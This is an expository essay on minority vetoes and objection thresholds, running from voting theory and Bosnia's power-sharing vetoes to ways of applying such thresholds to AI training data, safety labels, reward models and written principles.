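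Storable votes give a minority a chance to win but don't guarantee it. If the 90 residents expect the shopkeepers' plan, they need to save only one extra vote each to win by 180 to 100. If the road comes up first, the shopkeepers have only one vote each. The order of business therefore matters a great deal, and both sides have a reason to hide their plans. Outsiders can still buy votes. How people spend their votes also reveals only which decisions matter most to each of them, not who has more at stake, because someone with no serious worries gets as many votes as someone who may lose a livelihood.

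Dennis Mueller's voting by veto, published in 1978, removes the existing arrangement's advantage. Each member of a group proposes one option, and the existing arrangement is added to the list, so a group of three has four options. The members then take turns, in random order, striking out one option each, and the remaining option wins. Nobody can block everything, so a holdout has little power. Members also have a reason to propose options that others can accept, because somebody will probably strike out a selfish one.

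The procedure does not prevent strategic objection. Suppose Anna strikes first, then Ben, then Cat. They have proposed A, B and C, and S is the existing arrangement:

- Anna's order of preference is A, B, C, S.
- Ben's is B, C, A, S.
- Cat's is C, A, B, S.

If each removes the option they like least among those left, Anna removes S, Ben removes A and Cat removes B, so C wins. Anna can do better by removing C and leaving S, which all three like least. Ben then removes A, because Cat would otherwise choose it over B. Cat removes S, and B wins. Anna prefers B to C, so she has gained by objecting to an option other than her least favorite, though she had to know both of the others' preferences to do it.

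Mueller's method also does not stop two members from planning their strikes together, or an outsider from paying a member for a strike. It suits a small committee better than a large population, since 1,000 people would have to judge 1,001 proposals. A single strike gives little protection against several similar proposals that would all do the same harm. Later rules reduce these problems by giving coalitions vetoes in proportion to their size.

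## When opposed minorities can each block the other

Mueller's procedure always leaves one option because each member can strike out only one. Under an objection threshold, a group large enough to block one option can block any number of them. If two opposed groups each block everything the other would accept, nothing remains that both will allow. These conflicting vetoes need not be bluffs, because each group may sincerely find the other's options unacceptable.

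Suppose a town of 100 adults is choosing a mural for its library from six designs, numbered from the most religious (1) to the most secular (6), and any ten residents can block a design. Twenty devout residents object to designs 4, 5 and 6. Twenty secular residents object to 1, 2 and 3. The other 60 don't mind which design wins. Between them, the two groups block all six designs, although each design is acceptable to 80 of the 100 residents.

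The result then depends on whether residents can also object to the default, a blank wall. If they can, and ten do, no option is left, so somebody has to relax the threshold, find new designs or decide in some other way. If they can't, the wall stays blank, even if nobody wanted that.

An exempt default can also favour one side. If the wall already has a religious painting, the devout residents get what they want by blocking the secular designs, so they have no reason to compromise. A blank wall that both groups dislike would give them both a reason to negotiate.

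### How many objections it takes to block everything

Counting objections shows when a threshold is certain to leave at least one option unblocked. Let n be the number of people, m the number of options, q the objection threshold, and r the largest number of options that any one person objects to.

1. An option falls only if at least qn people object to it.
2. Blocking all m options therefore takes at least qmn objections.
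3. The n people make at most rn objections between them.
4. If rn is less than qmn, which is the same as r being less than qm, at least one option survives.

If r is at least qm, the objections may block every option, unless enough of them fall on the same few. Rounding can shift this boundary slightly in small groups. The table applies the count to 100 people and six options.

| Threshold | qm | Objections needed to block all six | At most 1 each | At most 2 each | At most 3 each |
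|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 60 | all may fall | all may fall | all may fall |
| 40% | 2.4 | 240 | one survives | one survives | all may fall |

At a 10% threshold, a group may be left with no options even if each person rejects only one of six. Sixty people with one objection each could block all six, and so could two camps of ten people with three objections each. The providers in the implant study recommended against an average of only 1.8 of the six concepts, which was enough to rule out all six at 10%.

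To help ensure that some option survives, a group could limit how many objections each person may make, which the previous section considered as a defence against bluffing, or add more options. With one objection each and a 10% threshold, 11 options are enough to guarantee a survivor. But adding options doesn't help if people object to the new ones too. If the two camps each reject half of whatever anyone proposes, r grows as fast as m, and only a threshold above one half guarantees a survivor.

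A veto threshold larger than one of the camps prevents total deadlock but may be unfair. If there were 15 devout residents and 25 secular ones, a 20% threshold would let the secular camp block every religious design while the devout camp could block nothing.

### Two readers and one book

Another possible remedy is to give people vetoes only over their own affairs. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) showed that even this can leave no acceptable option. Sen started from the idea that some choices, such as whether to sleep on one's back or belly, belong to one person whatever the majority thinks. His condition requires only that at least two people each have the final say over one pair of options, so he described it as individual liberty "in an extremely weak form".

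His example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sexual content, and two possible readers, whom he called Prude and Lewd. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

- Prude would most like nobody to read it. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it.
- Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than see it go unread.

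Now compare the options two at a time:

1. "Lewd reads" and "nobody reads" differ only in what Lewd does, so Lewd should decide between them. He prefers to read, which rules out "nobody reads".
2. "Prude reads" and "nobody reads" differ only in what Prude does, so Prude should decide. He prefers not to read, which rules out "Prude reads".
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", which rules out "Lewd reads".

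Each option loses to another, so the comparisons form a cycle, as the economics website Econlib shows in a table of the two men's preferences. The third step relies on the Pareto principle, that a group should not choose one option when everyone prefers another. Sen proved that no rule can respect both this principle and two people's rights for every possible set of preferences.

The theorem shows that rights and unanimous preferences can conflict, not that they always do. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, overlooks this limit when he concludes that a model trained democratically on human feedback cannot respect the private ethical preferences of more than one rater. Many groups of raters could have compatible preferences.

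The conflict arises only when people care about what others do in private. Prude and Lewd each have what Dworkin called an external preference, in this case a wish about what the other reads. If each cared only about his own reading, Lewd would read the book and Prude would be content. But a rule can't easily disregard external preferences, because some of them are generous.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied in 1974 that people can waive their rights. Prude has a right not to read the book, but if he uses that right, Lewd will read the book instead, which Prude likes even less. Prude therefore does better to give up his right and read it, on condition that Lewd does not. Both men prefer this to what happens if they insist on their rights, and the circle disappears.

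Gibbard's answer works well when people can make agreements and keep them. Sen later objected that somebody would have to check that Prude was really reading the book, which would intrude on his private life. Waivable rights also bring back the problems of holdouts and bought vetoes. For example, Lewd could pretend to want to read the book so that Prude would give him something for not reading it.

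In 1974, Robert Nozick rejected the idea that rights should help rank outcomes for society. In his view, people first use their rights, which fixes some facts about the world, and society can then choose only among the possibilities that remain. Once Prude decides not to read the book and Lewd decides to read it, society has nothing left to rank.

This removes the contradiction, because rights and unanimous preferences no longer determine the same ranking, but both men would still have preferred "Prude reads". Someone who thinks rights matter more than satisfying preferences can accept that outcome. Later work has not removed the conflict. Mapping Ignorance, a science website, reports that the philosopher Hun Chung extended the theorem to people who describe the same events differently.

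Narrowing the scope of minority vetoes reduces conflict but can't guarantee agreement. If a religious group is allowed to decide what its own schools teach, and other residents care strongly about it, each side may still find the other's decisions unacceptable.

### Mutual vetoes in Bosnia and Herzegovina

Bosnia and Herzegovina has some of the strongest mutual vetoes of any country. Its constitution is part of the Dayton peace agreement, which in 1995 ended a war that had killed about 100,000 people. The country consists of two "entities": the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina, where most people are Bosniaks or Croats, and Republika Srpska, where most are Serbs.

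In *The Dayton Concept of Performing Legislative and Other Functions*, the legal scholar Begić describes a parliament whose two houses must both approve every law. The House of Representatives has 28 members from the Federation and 14 from Republika Srpska. The House of Peoples has five Bosniak, five Croat and five Serb delegates.

Under "entity voting", if attempts at compromise fail, two thirds of the members from either entity can block a proposal that has a majority. In the House of Representatives, 10 members from Republika Srpska (24% of the house) or 19 from the Federation (45%) are enough.

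The second veto protects each people's "vital national interest". According to the European Student Think Tank's *Protection of the vital national interest in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2017), three delegates can invoke it, because three is a majority of a people's delegates in the House of Peoples. The proposal then needs a majority of the delegates from each of the three peoples. If another people's delegates dispute the claim, the case can go to the Constitutional Court.

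Bahtić-Kunrath (2011), in *Of veto players and entity-voting*, studied the laws that parliament adopted and rejected between 2006 and 2010. Parliament enacted 175 laws, and representatives from Republika Srpska blocked proposals by entity vote 50 times, according to *Minority Vetoes in Consociational Democracies* (Herenda, 2020), a law thesis that cites her figures. Bahtić-Kunrath concluded that entity voting let members from either entity "hijack" parliament for ethnic interests and discouraged them from compromising.

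Politicians used the vital-interest veto much less. Herenda counts 17 uses by March 2020, of which 15 came from Bosniaks, the largest of the three peoples, and two from Croats. Serb delegates may not have needed it because entity voting already protected them.

These counts are only a rough measure of the harm. Some of the blocked laws may have been bad, and parliament could have passed others later in a different form. But the counts also omit laws that nobody proposed. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, wrote in 2005 that the main problem was that politicians who expected a veto did not put the matter to a vote.

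The two entities have the same formal power to block, but that power is more useful to whoever prefers the default. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies*, a 2025 article on vetoes in ethnically divided societies, observes that Bosnian Serb parties have often used entity voting to weaken the central state. When a law to strengthen central institutions fails, those institutions stay weak, which is what the parties that blocked it wanted. The article also lists Lebanon and Northern Ireland as places where parties used vetoes for narrower aims.

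Attempts to change the constitution have met the same obstacle. A briefing paper from SWP, a German foreign-policy institute, describes talks in 2006 and 2007 that ended in deadlock even though polls showed strong public support for reform. Both sides wanted a different constitution, but Serb parties refused to give up entity voting, and a leading Bosniak party opposed the Serb proposal for a federal or confederal state.

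A default can also keep people in office. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, reports that the main Croat party, the HDZ, blocked a new government in the Federation for four years after the 2018 election. The government from the previous term, which included HDZ ministers, stayed in office.

### When mutual vetoes are worth their cost

The best defence of Bosnia's vetoes is that the war might not have ended without them. Herenda writes that the warring parties would not have made peace unless the constitution recognised them as separate groups, and that the vetoes were part of that settlement. Even Begić, who thinks the constitution has barely any democratic character, accepts that its purpose was to secure peace. A slow parliament is far better than a war, so this is a strong defence of the decision to adopt the vetoes in 1995.

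The danger that justified the vetoes is a weaker reason to keep the same rules for decades, because it may have faded. Finding out is hard, since those who hold the vetoes can block any experiment with weaker ones. Removing the vetoes could also bring the danger back if peace still depends on each group feeling secure.

The political scientist Arend Lijphart, who developed the theory of power-sharing between ethnic groups in the late 1960s, expected mutual vetoes to cause little deadlock. He gave three reasons: each group would fear retaliation, merely having a veto would make it feel secure, and everyone would see that deadlock hurt them all. The third reason holds only if every group dislikes what happens when no decision is made.

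Belgium fits his expectation best. Its Dutch-speaking and French-speaking members of parliament can each ring an "alarm bell" over a bill that threatens their community. This suspends the bill for 30 days while the government, which has equal numbers of ministers from both groups, looks for a solution. If the ministers fail, the government will almost certainly have to resign. Politicians used the procedure only twice up to 2019, and the second time, in 2010, the government fell.

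In Bosnia, the entities run most public services, so daily life continues when the central parliament is stuck. Herenda notes that this makes deadlock easier to tolerate. It limits the damage from a veto, but it also means parties lose less by using one. Belgium's record is therefore good evidence that what parties lose by using a veto affects how often they use it, although the two countries differ in many other ways, including their recent history of war.

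Northern Ireland has tried to make parties justify their vetoes. If 30 members of its Assembly sign a "petition of concern", a measure needs support from both unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* counts 159 petitions between 1998 and 2017. Nine concerned the Irish language, which plausibly matters to a community's identity, but 19 concerned welfare reform and five concerned same-sex marriage. For some years, the Democratic Unionist Party had enough seats to submit petitions alone.

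Reforms in 2020 required petitions to have signatures from at least two parties and a written statement of the grounds. Members submitted no petitions in the next two years, but in February 2022 the Democratic Unionists brought down the executive in a dispute over trade after Brexit. The reforms may have worked, but two years is a short test, and a party that can bring down the government has another way to block decisions.

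*Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* goes further and argues that a veto should be allowed only for reasons that are fair to everyone's interests. Human rights law would guide that judgment, and an equality commission might make it. This would help most when a party uses a communal veto for an ordinary political aim. Where two communities have equally serious claims, the judge would still have to decide which one loses.

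Mutual vetoes also do not protect people in smaller, unrecognised groups, and can help to keep them out of office. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, because the constitution barred them from standing for Bosnia's presidency and its House of Peoples. Begić blames the country's failure to carry out the judgment on parliament's blocking procedures, which protect three large groups from one another.

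### Vetoes in proportion to size

In *The proportional veto principle*, the economist Hervé Moulin (1981) proposed a way to give every group some power to block options without the risk that all of them are blocked. His rule limits the number of options a group can veto according to the group's size, rather than letting any large enough group veto as many as it likes. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) adapts the rule to AI policies and summarises the idea as letting x% of the people veto x% of the options.

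More exactly, if there are n people and m options, a coalition T with |T| members can block

⌈m|T|/n⌉ − 1

options, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. A coalition here is any set of people with the relevant preferences in common, whether or not they have ever met. With 100 people and six options, the formula gives these results:

| Size of coalition | m\|T\|/n | Options it can block |
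|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 17 | 1.02 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 40 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 50 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 | 6 | 5 |

Rounding up and subtracting one keeps the number of designs each coalition can block just below its proportional share. Otherwise, two opposed halves of the town could each block three designs, which would leave none.

To block an option, the members of a coalition must also agree on what they want instead. They block an option c if they all prefer every option in some set B to c, and if they have enough vetoes to rule out everything outside B, including c. The options that no coalition blocks make up the proportional veto core.

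The core always contains at least one option, for much the same reason as in the earlier count of objections:

1. Give each person slightly less than m/n units of veto, and suppose that removing an option costs one unit in total.
2. People take turns to spend their units on the option they like least among those left. Together they have fewer than m units, so at least one option, c, survives.
3. Suppose some coalition blocks c because its members all prefer the options in B. As long as c remains, they never spend anything on B, so they spend all their units outside it.
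4. If the shortfall in step 1 is small enough, those units are enough to remove everything outside B, including c. But c survived, so no coalition can block it.

The library mural example shows the difference from a flat threshold. The devout camp ranks the designs from 1 to 6, and the secular camp ranks them in the reverse order. Each camp has 20 members, so each can block one design. The other 60 residents are indifferent between the designs, so they join no coalition.

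| Rule | Designs blocked | Designs left |
|---|---|---|
| 10% threshold | all six | none |
| 25% threshold | none | all six |
| Proportional veto | 1 and 6 | 2, 3, 4 and 5 |

A flat threshold gives the two camps too much power if it is below 20% and none if it is above. The proportional veto lets each camp block the design it likes least. If the camps grew to 40 members each, each could block two designs, leaving only 3 and 4, the designs closest to a compromise.

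Compromises are especially vulnerable to a flat threshold because it adds up objections from people who want opposite things. If 6% of residents find a design too religious and another 6% find it not religious enough, 12% object and a 10% threshold removes it. The proportional veto does not combine these objections, because the two groups have no alternative they both prefer.

*The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) shows what happens without this requirement, using an example in which one voter ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a. Under Moulin's rule, the first voter blocks c and the second blocks a, which leaves b. If the voters could combine their vetoes without agreeing on an alternative, they could also block b, because the first prefers a and the second prefers c, and no option would be left.

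### What the proportional veto gives up

The drawback of the guarantee is that people may have to live with something they find unacceptable. The devout residents objected to three designs but can block only one, so design 4 or 5 may still win. That seems a fair compromise if their objection is a matter of taste, but if designs 4 and 5 insult their religion, removing only design 6 does them little good. Moulin's rule uses rankings, which don't show which designs an objector finds unacceptable.

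Small groups lose the most under the proportional veto, because blocking one option takes more than n/m people, where n is the number of people and m is the number of options. With six options, a group needs more than 16.7% of the population to block one, and a 6% minority can block an option only if there are at least 17. A parliament usually chooses between one proposal and the status quo, so there are only two options, blocking either takes more than half the group, and the proportional veto is equivalent to majority rule.

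In an example from *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020), four voters choose among five options, so each can block one, and only one option survives. When a fifth voter joins, nobody can block anything alone, and four options survive. Ianovski and Kondratev also calculate that when many voters rank a few options at random, about half the options survive on average. So the rule usually needs a second step to choose a winner, as value dams and flows does.

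The result also depends on which options are on the list. In another of their examples, 60 people rank three options a, b, c, while 40 rank them b, c, a. Each group can block one option, so the 60 block c, the 40 block a, and b wins. Everybody prefers b to c, so c cannot win. But if c is taken off the list, there are only two options and the 40 can no longer block a. The 60 can still block b, so a wins. Whoever draws up the list can therefore decide the outcome by including or leaving out an option that nobody would choose.

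Near-copies have a similar effect. If the organisers of the mural competition add two versions of design 6 with different borders, there are eight designs. The devout camp can still block only one, so two versions of the design it likes least remain. The organisers can do this without breaking any rule, and a group that proposes many designs may do it unintentionally.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) uses a more general definition that weights the options instead of counting them equally. If the three versions of design 6 share the weight of one design, a sixth of the total, the devout camp, with a fifth of the population, can block all three. This solves the problem of copies if people agree on what counts as a copy. Someone still has to set the weights, which determine how much each group can block.

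The proportional veto is therefore best suited to a choice among many different options, where any result is better than none. It would do little to reassure Bosnia's communities as long as their parliament votes on one bill at a time. Ten members from Republika Srpska can now block a law, but under the proportional veto they could block one version of it only if there were at least five to choose from.

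## Where an objection threshold would fit in AI training

An AI developer makes millions of small decisions about what a model should learn, and most of them offer only two options, such as keeping or dropping a web page. With two options, the proportional veto is the same as majority rule. A developer who wanted to let a minority block something would therefore need an objection threshold, and could apply one at any of four stages.

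| Stage | What people judge | Usual way of combining judgments | Default outcome if objectors block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing text | Samples of text from the web | A classifier's cut-off score | The text is left out |
| Labelling | One request or answer | Majority of a small panel | The item counts as unsafe |
| Comparing answers | Two answers to the same request | Pooled choices, or the majority's choice | The model refuses |
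| Writing principles | Proposed rules of behaviour | The developer decides | The principle is omitted |

### Choosing the text a model first learns from

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, much of it from the web. There is too much for anyone to read, so developers typically have people or an AI model judge a sample, train a classifier (a smaller model that sorts items into categories) on those judgments, and use it to score the rest. They then drop whatever scores above a cut-off.

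Classifiers can disagree widely about the same text. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, ran several classifiers on 1.25 million news-site comments that people recruited online had already rated. The raters' votes labeled 7.6% of the comments toxic. At their usual settings, one classifier flagged 3.8% and another 37.3%. Yue was studying how researchers measure toxicity in conversations, but a developer who filtered training data with these classifiers would face the same differences.

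A classifier trained on majority labels estimates the chance that most of a panel would object to a passage, so a cut-off of 0.1 is not a 10% objection threshold. If 10% of people object to a passage, a majority of a five-person panel will almost never object to it. An accurate classifier would score the passage at about 0.01, and a cut-off of 0.1 would not remove it. To apply a 10% objection threshold, the developer would have to train the classifier to predict the share of people who object, and drop the passage if that share reached 10%.

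When people object to a subject, and not just to one author's treatment of it, a filter can remove much of what anyone has written about that subject, because it applies the same test to every page. Leaving text out still looks safe, since nobody sees the gap and one missing page hardly changes a model that learns from billions.

### Labelling items as safe or unsafe

Developers also need labels for individual requests and answers, to train the filters that guard a finished model and to test the model itself. They still usually decide these labels by majority vote. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training such filters, 12 annotators made 86,736 annotations, at least three per item, and the majority decided whether each conversation was safe. The annotators agreed about 74% of the time.

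An objection threshold would change only the labels of disputed items, which may be few. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), panels of three people judged whether the actions of AI agents, models that carry out tasks as well as answering questions, were safe. The panels were unanimous in 70 of 84 cases and split two to one in the other 14. An any-flag rule, under which a single objection marks an item unsafe, could change only those 14 labels, and only where the outvoted annotator thought the action unsafe.

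Some projects discard disputed items. *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety test in several languages, uses five AI models as annotators and keeps an item only if at least four of them agree. Two dissenting models can therefore block either label, which removes the item from the test. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the test omits the cases on which a model most needs checking.

### What a small panel can detect

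Suppose 10% of people truly object to an item, and five randomly chosen raters look at it. The panel will include at least one objector 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵) and a majority of objectors less than 1% of the time. Majority rule will therefore almost never detect a minority of this size, and even a rule that needs only one rater to flag the item will miss it 59% of the time.

Raters also flag items by mistake. If each rater accidentally flags 5% of the items that nobody objects to, a rule that blocks any flagged item will block 23% of those items with five raters and 40% with ten, because each added rater is another chance of a mistake. Requiring two flags out of ten cuts the false blocks to 9%.

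The table compares these rules with a much larger panel. It assumes that true objectors always flag the item and that everyone else flags it by mistake 5% of the time.

| Flags needed to block | Blocked when nobody objects | Blocked when 10% object |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 54% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 1 of 10 | 40% | 79% |
| 2 of 10 | 9% | 44% |
| 10 of 100 | 3% | 93% |

If one item in ten has a 10% minority against it and nobody objects to the rest, then a rule that blocks an item when one of five raters flags it would mostly act on mistaken flags: 79% of the items it blocked would be ones that nobody objects to. With a low threshold and a small panel, developers cannot distinguish minority objections from mistakes. They can with a panel of 100, but it costs twenty times as much per item as a panel of five. With ten raters or fewer, one flag is at least 10% of the panel, so a 10%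 threshold lets any single rater block an item.

An error rate of 5% is realistic. In Yue's data, a single rater flagged 6.5% of the comments that the majority of the other raters called non-toxic. Some of those flags were probably sincere, but the votes alone do not show which. About a quarter of the comments labelled non-toxic had been marked by at least one rater as toxic or as a particular kind of abuse, such as an insult or a threat. Counting every such flag would raise the share of blocked comments from 7.6% to about 31%.

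The same doubt applies to research that defends outvoted raters. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines disagreement over where offensive language becomes hate speech, and suggests that training on majority labels makes models overconfident in exactly these cases. It also concedes that a two-to-one split may occur because one annotator misread the post.

The calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently, which is doubtful when the raters are AI models. Yue found that Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, flagged 12% of non-toxic comments without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. All seven AI models Yue tested had this bias, so adding more of them to a panel would not remove it. An any-flag panel of such models would block many friendly replies just because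 they address someone. There is also no reason to think one AI model out of three represents a third of any human population.

A developer can learn more from small panels by looking for patterns across items. Suppose 200 jokes about one religion each go to five raters, making 1,000 ratings. Mistakes alone would produce about 50 flags. If 10% of people object to such jokes, there would be about 145 flags, far too many to be explained by mistakes alone. The developer could then apply the threshold to that type of joke rather than to each joke. A pattern can still come from a shared bias, as with the word "you", so someone would have to check what the flagged items have in common.

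Another remedy is to let a single objection start a review. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two people and a language model label each item separately. If they disagree, a senior annotator and a second model each propose an answer, and three people who had not labelled the item vote on the proposals without knowing who made them. This deals well with mistakes, but the final vote can still go against a sincere minority. A larger second panel would help. Under one such rule, a flag from any of five raters would send an item to 100 new raters, and ten flags from the new raters would block it. Items that nobody objects to would need an average of 28 ratings each, and only 0.6% of them would be blocked. But the rule would catch only half of the items that 10% of people object to, because the first panel would miss the rest.

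### Datasets that already use low thresholds

Rules that label an item harmful on a single annotator's flag appear to be rare, and most published rules that favour objectors are milder. In *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026), a collection of labelled song excerpts, four annotators judged each of 158 excerpts, and a two–two tie counted as toxic. Yue's labels work similarly: a comment counts as toxic if at least half its raters say so, and most comments had four raters. If each annotator errs 5% of the time, a two-of-four rule wrongly marks 1.4% of harmless excerpts. But it does little for small minorities, because a panel of four will include at least two members of a 10% minority only 5% of the time.

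The song dataset marks an excerpt as uncertain if any of its four annotators was unsure, but this doesn't change the excerpt's toxicity label. The mark records a minority's judgment with almost no downside and lets later users of the data decide what to do with it.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to a true minority veto. It describes models that use annotators' past labels to infer the rules by which they judge items unsafe. For most demographic groups, it found rules that marked some items unsafe that the majority had labelled safe. It proposes adding those rules to the majority's, so that the combined model takes account of items that any group considers harmful. Because this method looks for consistent patterns, single mistakes affect it less than they would affect a count of individual flags. But the added rules can only make the combined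 model stricter, so they don't help a group that thinks the majority is too strict.

Two projects that compared several rules chose stricter ones. For *LionGuard* (2024), a filter for local forms of unsafe content, researchers had three AI models label texts. They required all three "unsafe" votes rather than two because this gave more accurate labels. Any one model could therefore veto the "unsafe" label, which favoured keeping text. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) rejected an "optimistic any-vote" rule and used the majority of three AI judges to decide whether a model had refused a request. Both choices make sense if the aim is to match a correct answer, but neither is evidence about what to do when people disagree about values.

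### Comparing answers to train a reward model

In the third stage, raters choose between two answers, and the reward model learns from their choices how to score answers. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argued that fitting one reward model to many people's choices is already a rather opaque way of combining their preferences. They urged developers to choose the rule for combining preferences deliberately, using social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions.

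Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had already identified the rule. They proved that standard reward training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting method named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda score is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over the other answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out a short proof:

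1. Training adjusts the scores until the average win rate that the formula predicts for each answer equals the answer's actual average win rate.
2. Against the same set of rivals, a higher score always gives a higher predicted win rate.
3. The answer with the higher actual win rate must therefore have the higher score.

Suppose 100 raters judge three answers to a question. Fifty-five rank them A, B, C, and 45 rank them B, C, A.

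| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 2 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 1 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | 0 |

If the developer keeps every rater's choice, B gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A. If the developer first reduces each pair to the majority's choice, A ranks first. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers do this, which turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule. Under that rule, the answer that beats the most other answers by majority vote ranks first. A step that looks like data cleaning can therefore change which answer the model learns to give.

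In this example the Borda count works a little like a veto, because it passes over the answer that 45 raters like least and picks one that nobody ranks last. But how large a minority must be to get this protection depends on the number of answers being compared. Suppose that, among m answers, the majority ranks A first and B second, while the minority ranks B first and A last. Then B beats A only if the minority is larger than 1/m of the raters, which is a third with three answers and a tenth with ten.

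The number of candidate answers is often accidental. An AI model usually writes them, and it may produce eight versions of essentially the same answer. In the example, adding seven copies of C would lower the share needed to displace A from a third to a tenth, even though nobody decided to protect smaller minorities. Halpern and colleagues report that standard reward training is also sensitive to such near-copies, and that giving less weight to answers with many close neighbours can correct this sensitivity.

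With only two answers, the Borda count is the same as a majority vote, and a minority's preferences can have no effect on the result. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Answers improve slightly for the majority, while poorer students lose information they need to afford college.

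The next step of training can make the imbalance much larger. The standard method multiplies each answer's probability by e^(β × score), where β sets how strongly training pushes the model towards high scores, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If 80% of raters prefer the answer without the grant, its score is 1.4 points higher. If the two answers were equally likely before this step and β = 3, the model then gives the majority's answer 98.5% of the time. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) list this erasure of rare but important preferences among the known failures of the standard method.

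Strong feelings make little difference because a rater can only pick one answer or the other. By the formula, someone whose preference for A has a strength of 1 chooses it 73% of the time, and someone whose preference has a strength of 5 chooses it 99% of the time. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, standard training discounts the choices of people who strongly favour one answer. A value dam does the opposite by giving strong objections priority.

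An objection threshold would therefore require also asking raters whether they find each answer unacceptable. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is evenly and bitterly divided. With the added question, the developer could discard answers whose objections reached the threshold and use the comparisons to rank the rest. This step would fit naturally into one of Conitzer and colleagues' proposals. They suggest that a jury rank the answers to each request, and that a voting rule the developer has openly chosen combine the rankings before the reward model learns from them.

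If every candidate answer reached the objection threshold, the model would learn to refuse. This is most likely when people object to the subject of a request, because no rewording will satisfy them. But a student who needs to know about the Pell Grant may find a refusal unacceptable too.

Filtering the training data would not guarantee that the finished model's answers complied with the threshold. The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each answer, but a real reward model has to score unrated answers by their resemblance to others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that some simple reward models can score one answer above another even when every rater preferred the second. If training can override a unanimous judgment, it can also override a veto, so a developer would have to test the finished model's answers with a new panel.

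### Writing the principles

Some developers replace many of the raters' comparisons with a written list of principles, often called a constitution. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, an AI model criticises and revises its own answers using principles from the list. A model then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and its choices train the reward model. Conitzer and colleagues point out that somebody must still write the principles, so the question of whose views count remains. The researchers who wrote the first list admitted they did so "in a fairly ad-hoc way".

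A developer could instead ask the public to judge each proposed principle and omit any that 10% strongly oppose. An objection threshold is most practical at this stage because there are few items to judge. If 1,000 people each judged 50 principles, they would make 50,000 judgments, fewer than the annotators made for *Aegis2.0*. If those people were a random sample, a measured 10% would be accurate to within about two percentage points. People could also discuss a principle and explain why they oppose it, which is hardly possible for millions of separate items.

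Omission is a less predictable default than the other three. Blocking a text or an answer usually makes a model more cautious, but omitting a principle that restricts the model can do the opposite. If 12% of people oppose a principle against giving gambling tips, leaving it out makes the model freer to give them. If another 15% oppose a principle in favour of giving the tips, the constitution doesn't cover the subject, and the model's behaviour depends on its other principles and its earlier training. Most people would find that behaviour hard to predict, so they could not judge whether to object.

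A vaguely worded principle can pass an objection threshold even when people disagree about how to apply it. Almost nobody would oppose "be respectful", for example, but people may disagree about whether a particular joke is respectful. An objection threshold on principles therefore protects a minority from rules it can see are against its interests, but gives it much less protection from how the model applies the rules that pass.

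### Alternatives to a veto

Several methods take account of minority views without giving the minority a veto. The simplest is to record the disagreement in the data. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a safety dataset of images and text, sorts requests and answers into five levels, from unanimously safe to unanimously unsafe according to three AI judges, with three levels of disagreement in between. Users of the data can then decide for themselves how to treat disputed items.

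Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that reward models predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. A cautious developer can then judge an answer by the low end of its range. Suppose 88% of people would give an answer 8 out of 10 and 12% would give it 1. The average is 7.2, but the 10th percentile, the highest score that the harshest tenth of people would give, is 1. If only 8% gave it 1, the 10th percentile would be 8. Scoring by the 10th percentile is therefore close to a 10% objection threshold, but it ranks answers without removing any, so the model can still choose the best of a bad set. In their experiments, cautious scoring made the reward model much less likely to prefer answers in which a user had tricked a chatbot into breaking its rules.

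Other methods protect the group that is worst off. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, estimates a separate reward for each group of people and trains the model to raise the lowest one. If one answer scores 9 for one group and 3 for another, while a second answer scores 6 and 5, the method favours the second. Unlike a veto, this always yields an answer, and a group gains nothing by rejecting everything. But the developer has to decide what the groups are. A very small group can also have more influence than under a 10% threshold, because its influence depends on how badly off it is, regardless of its size.

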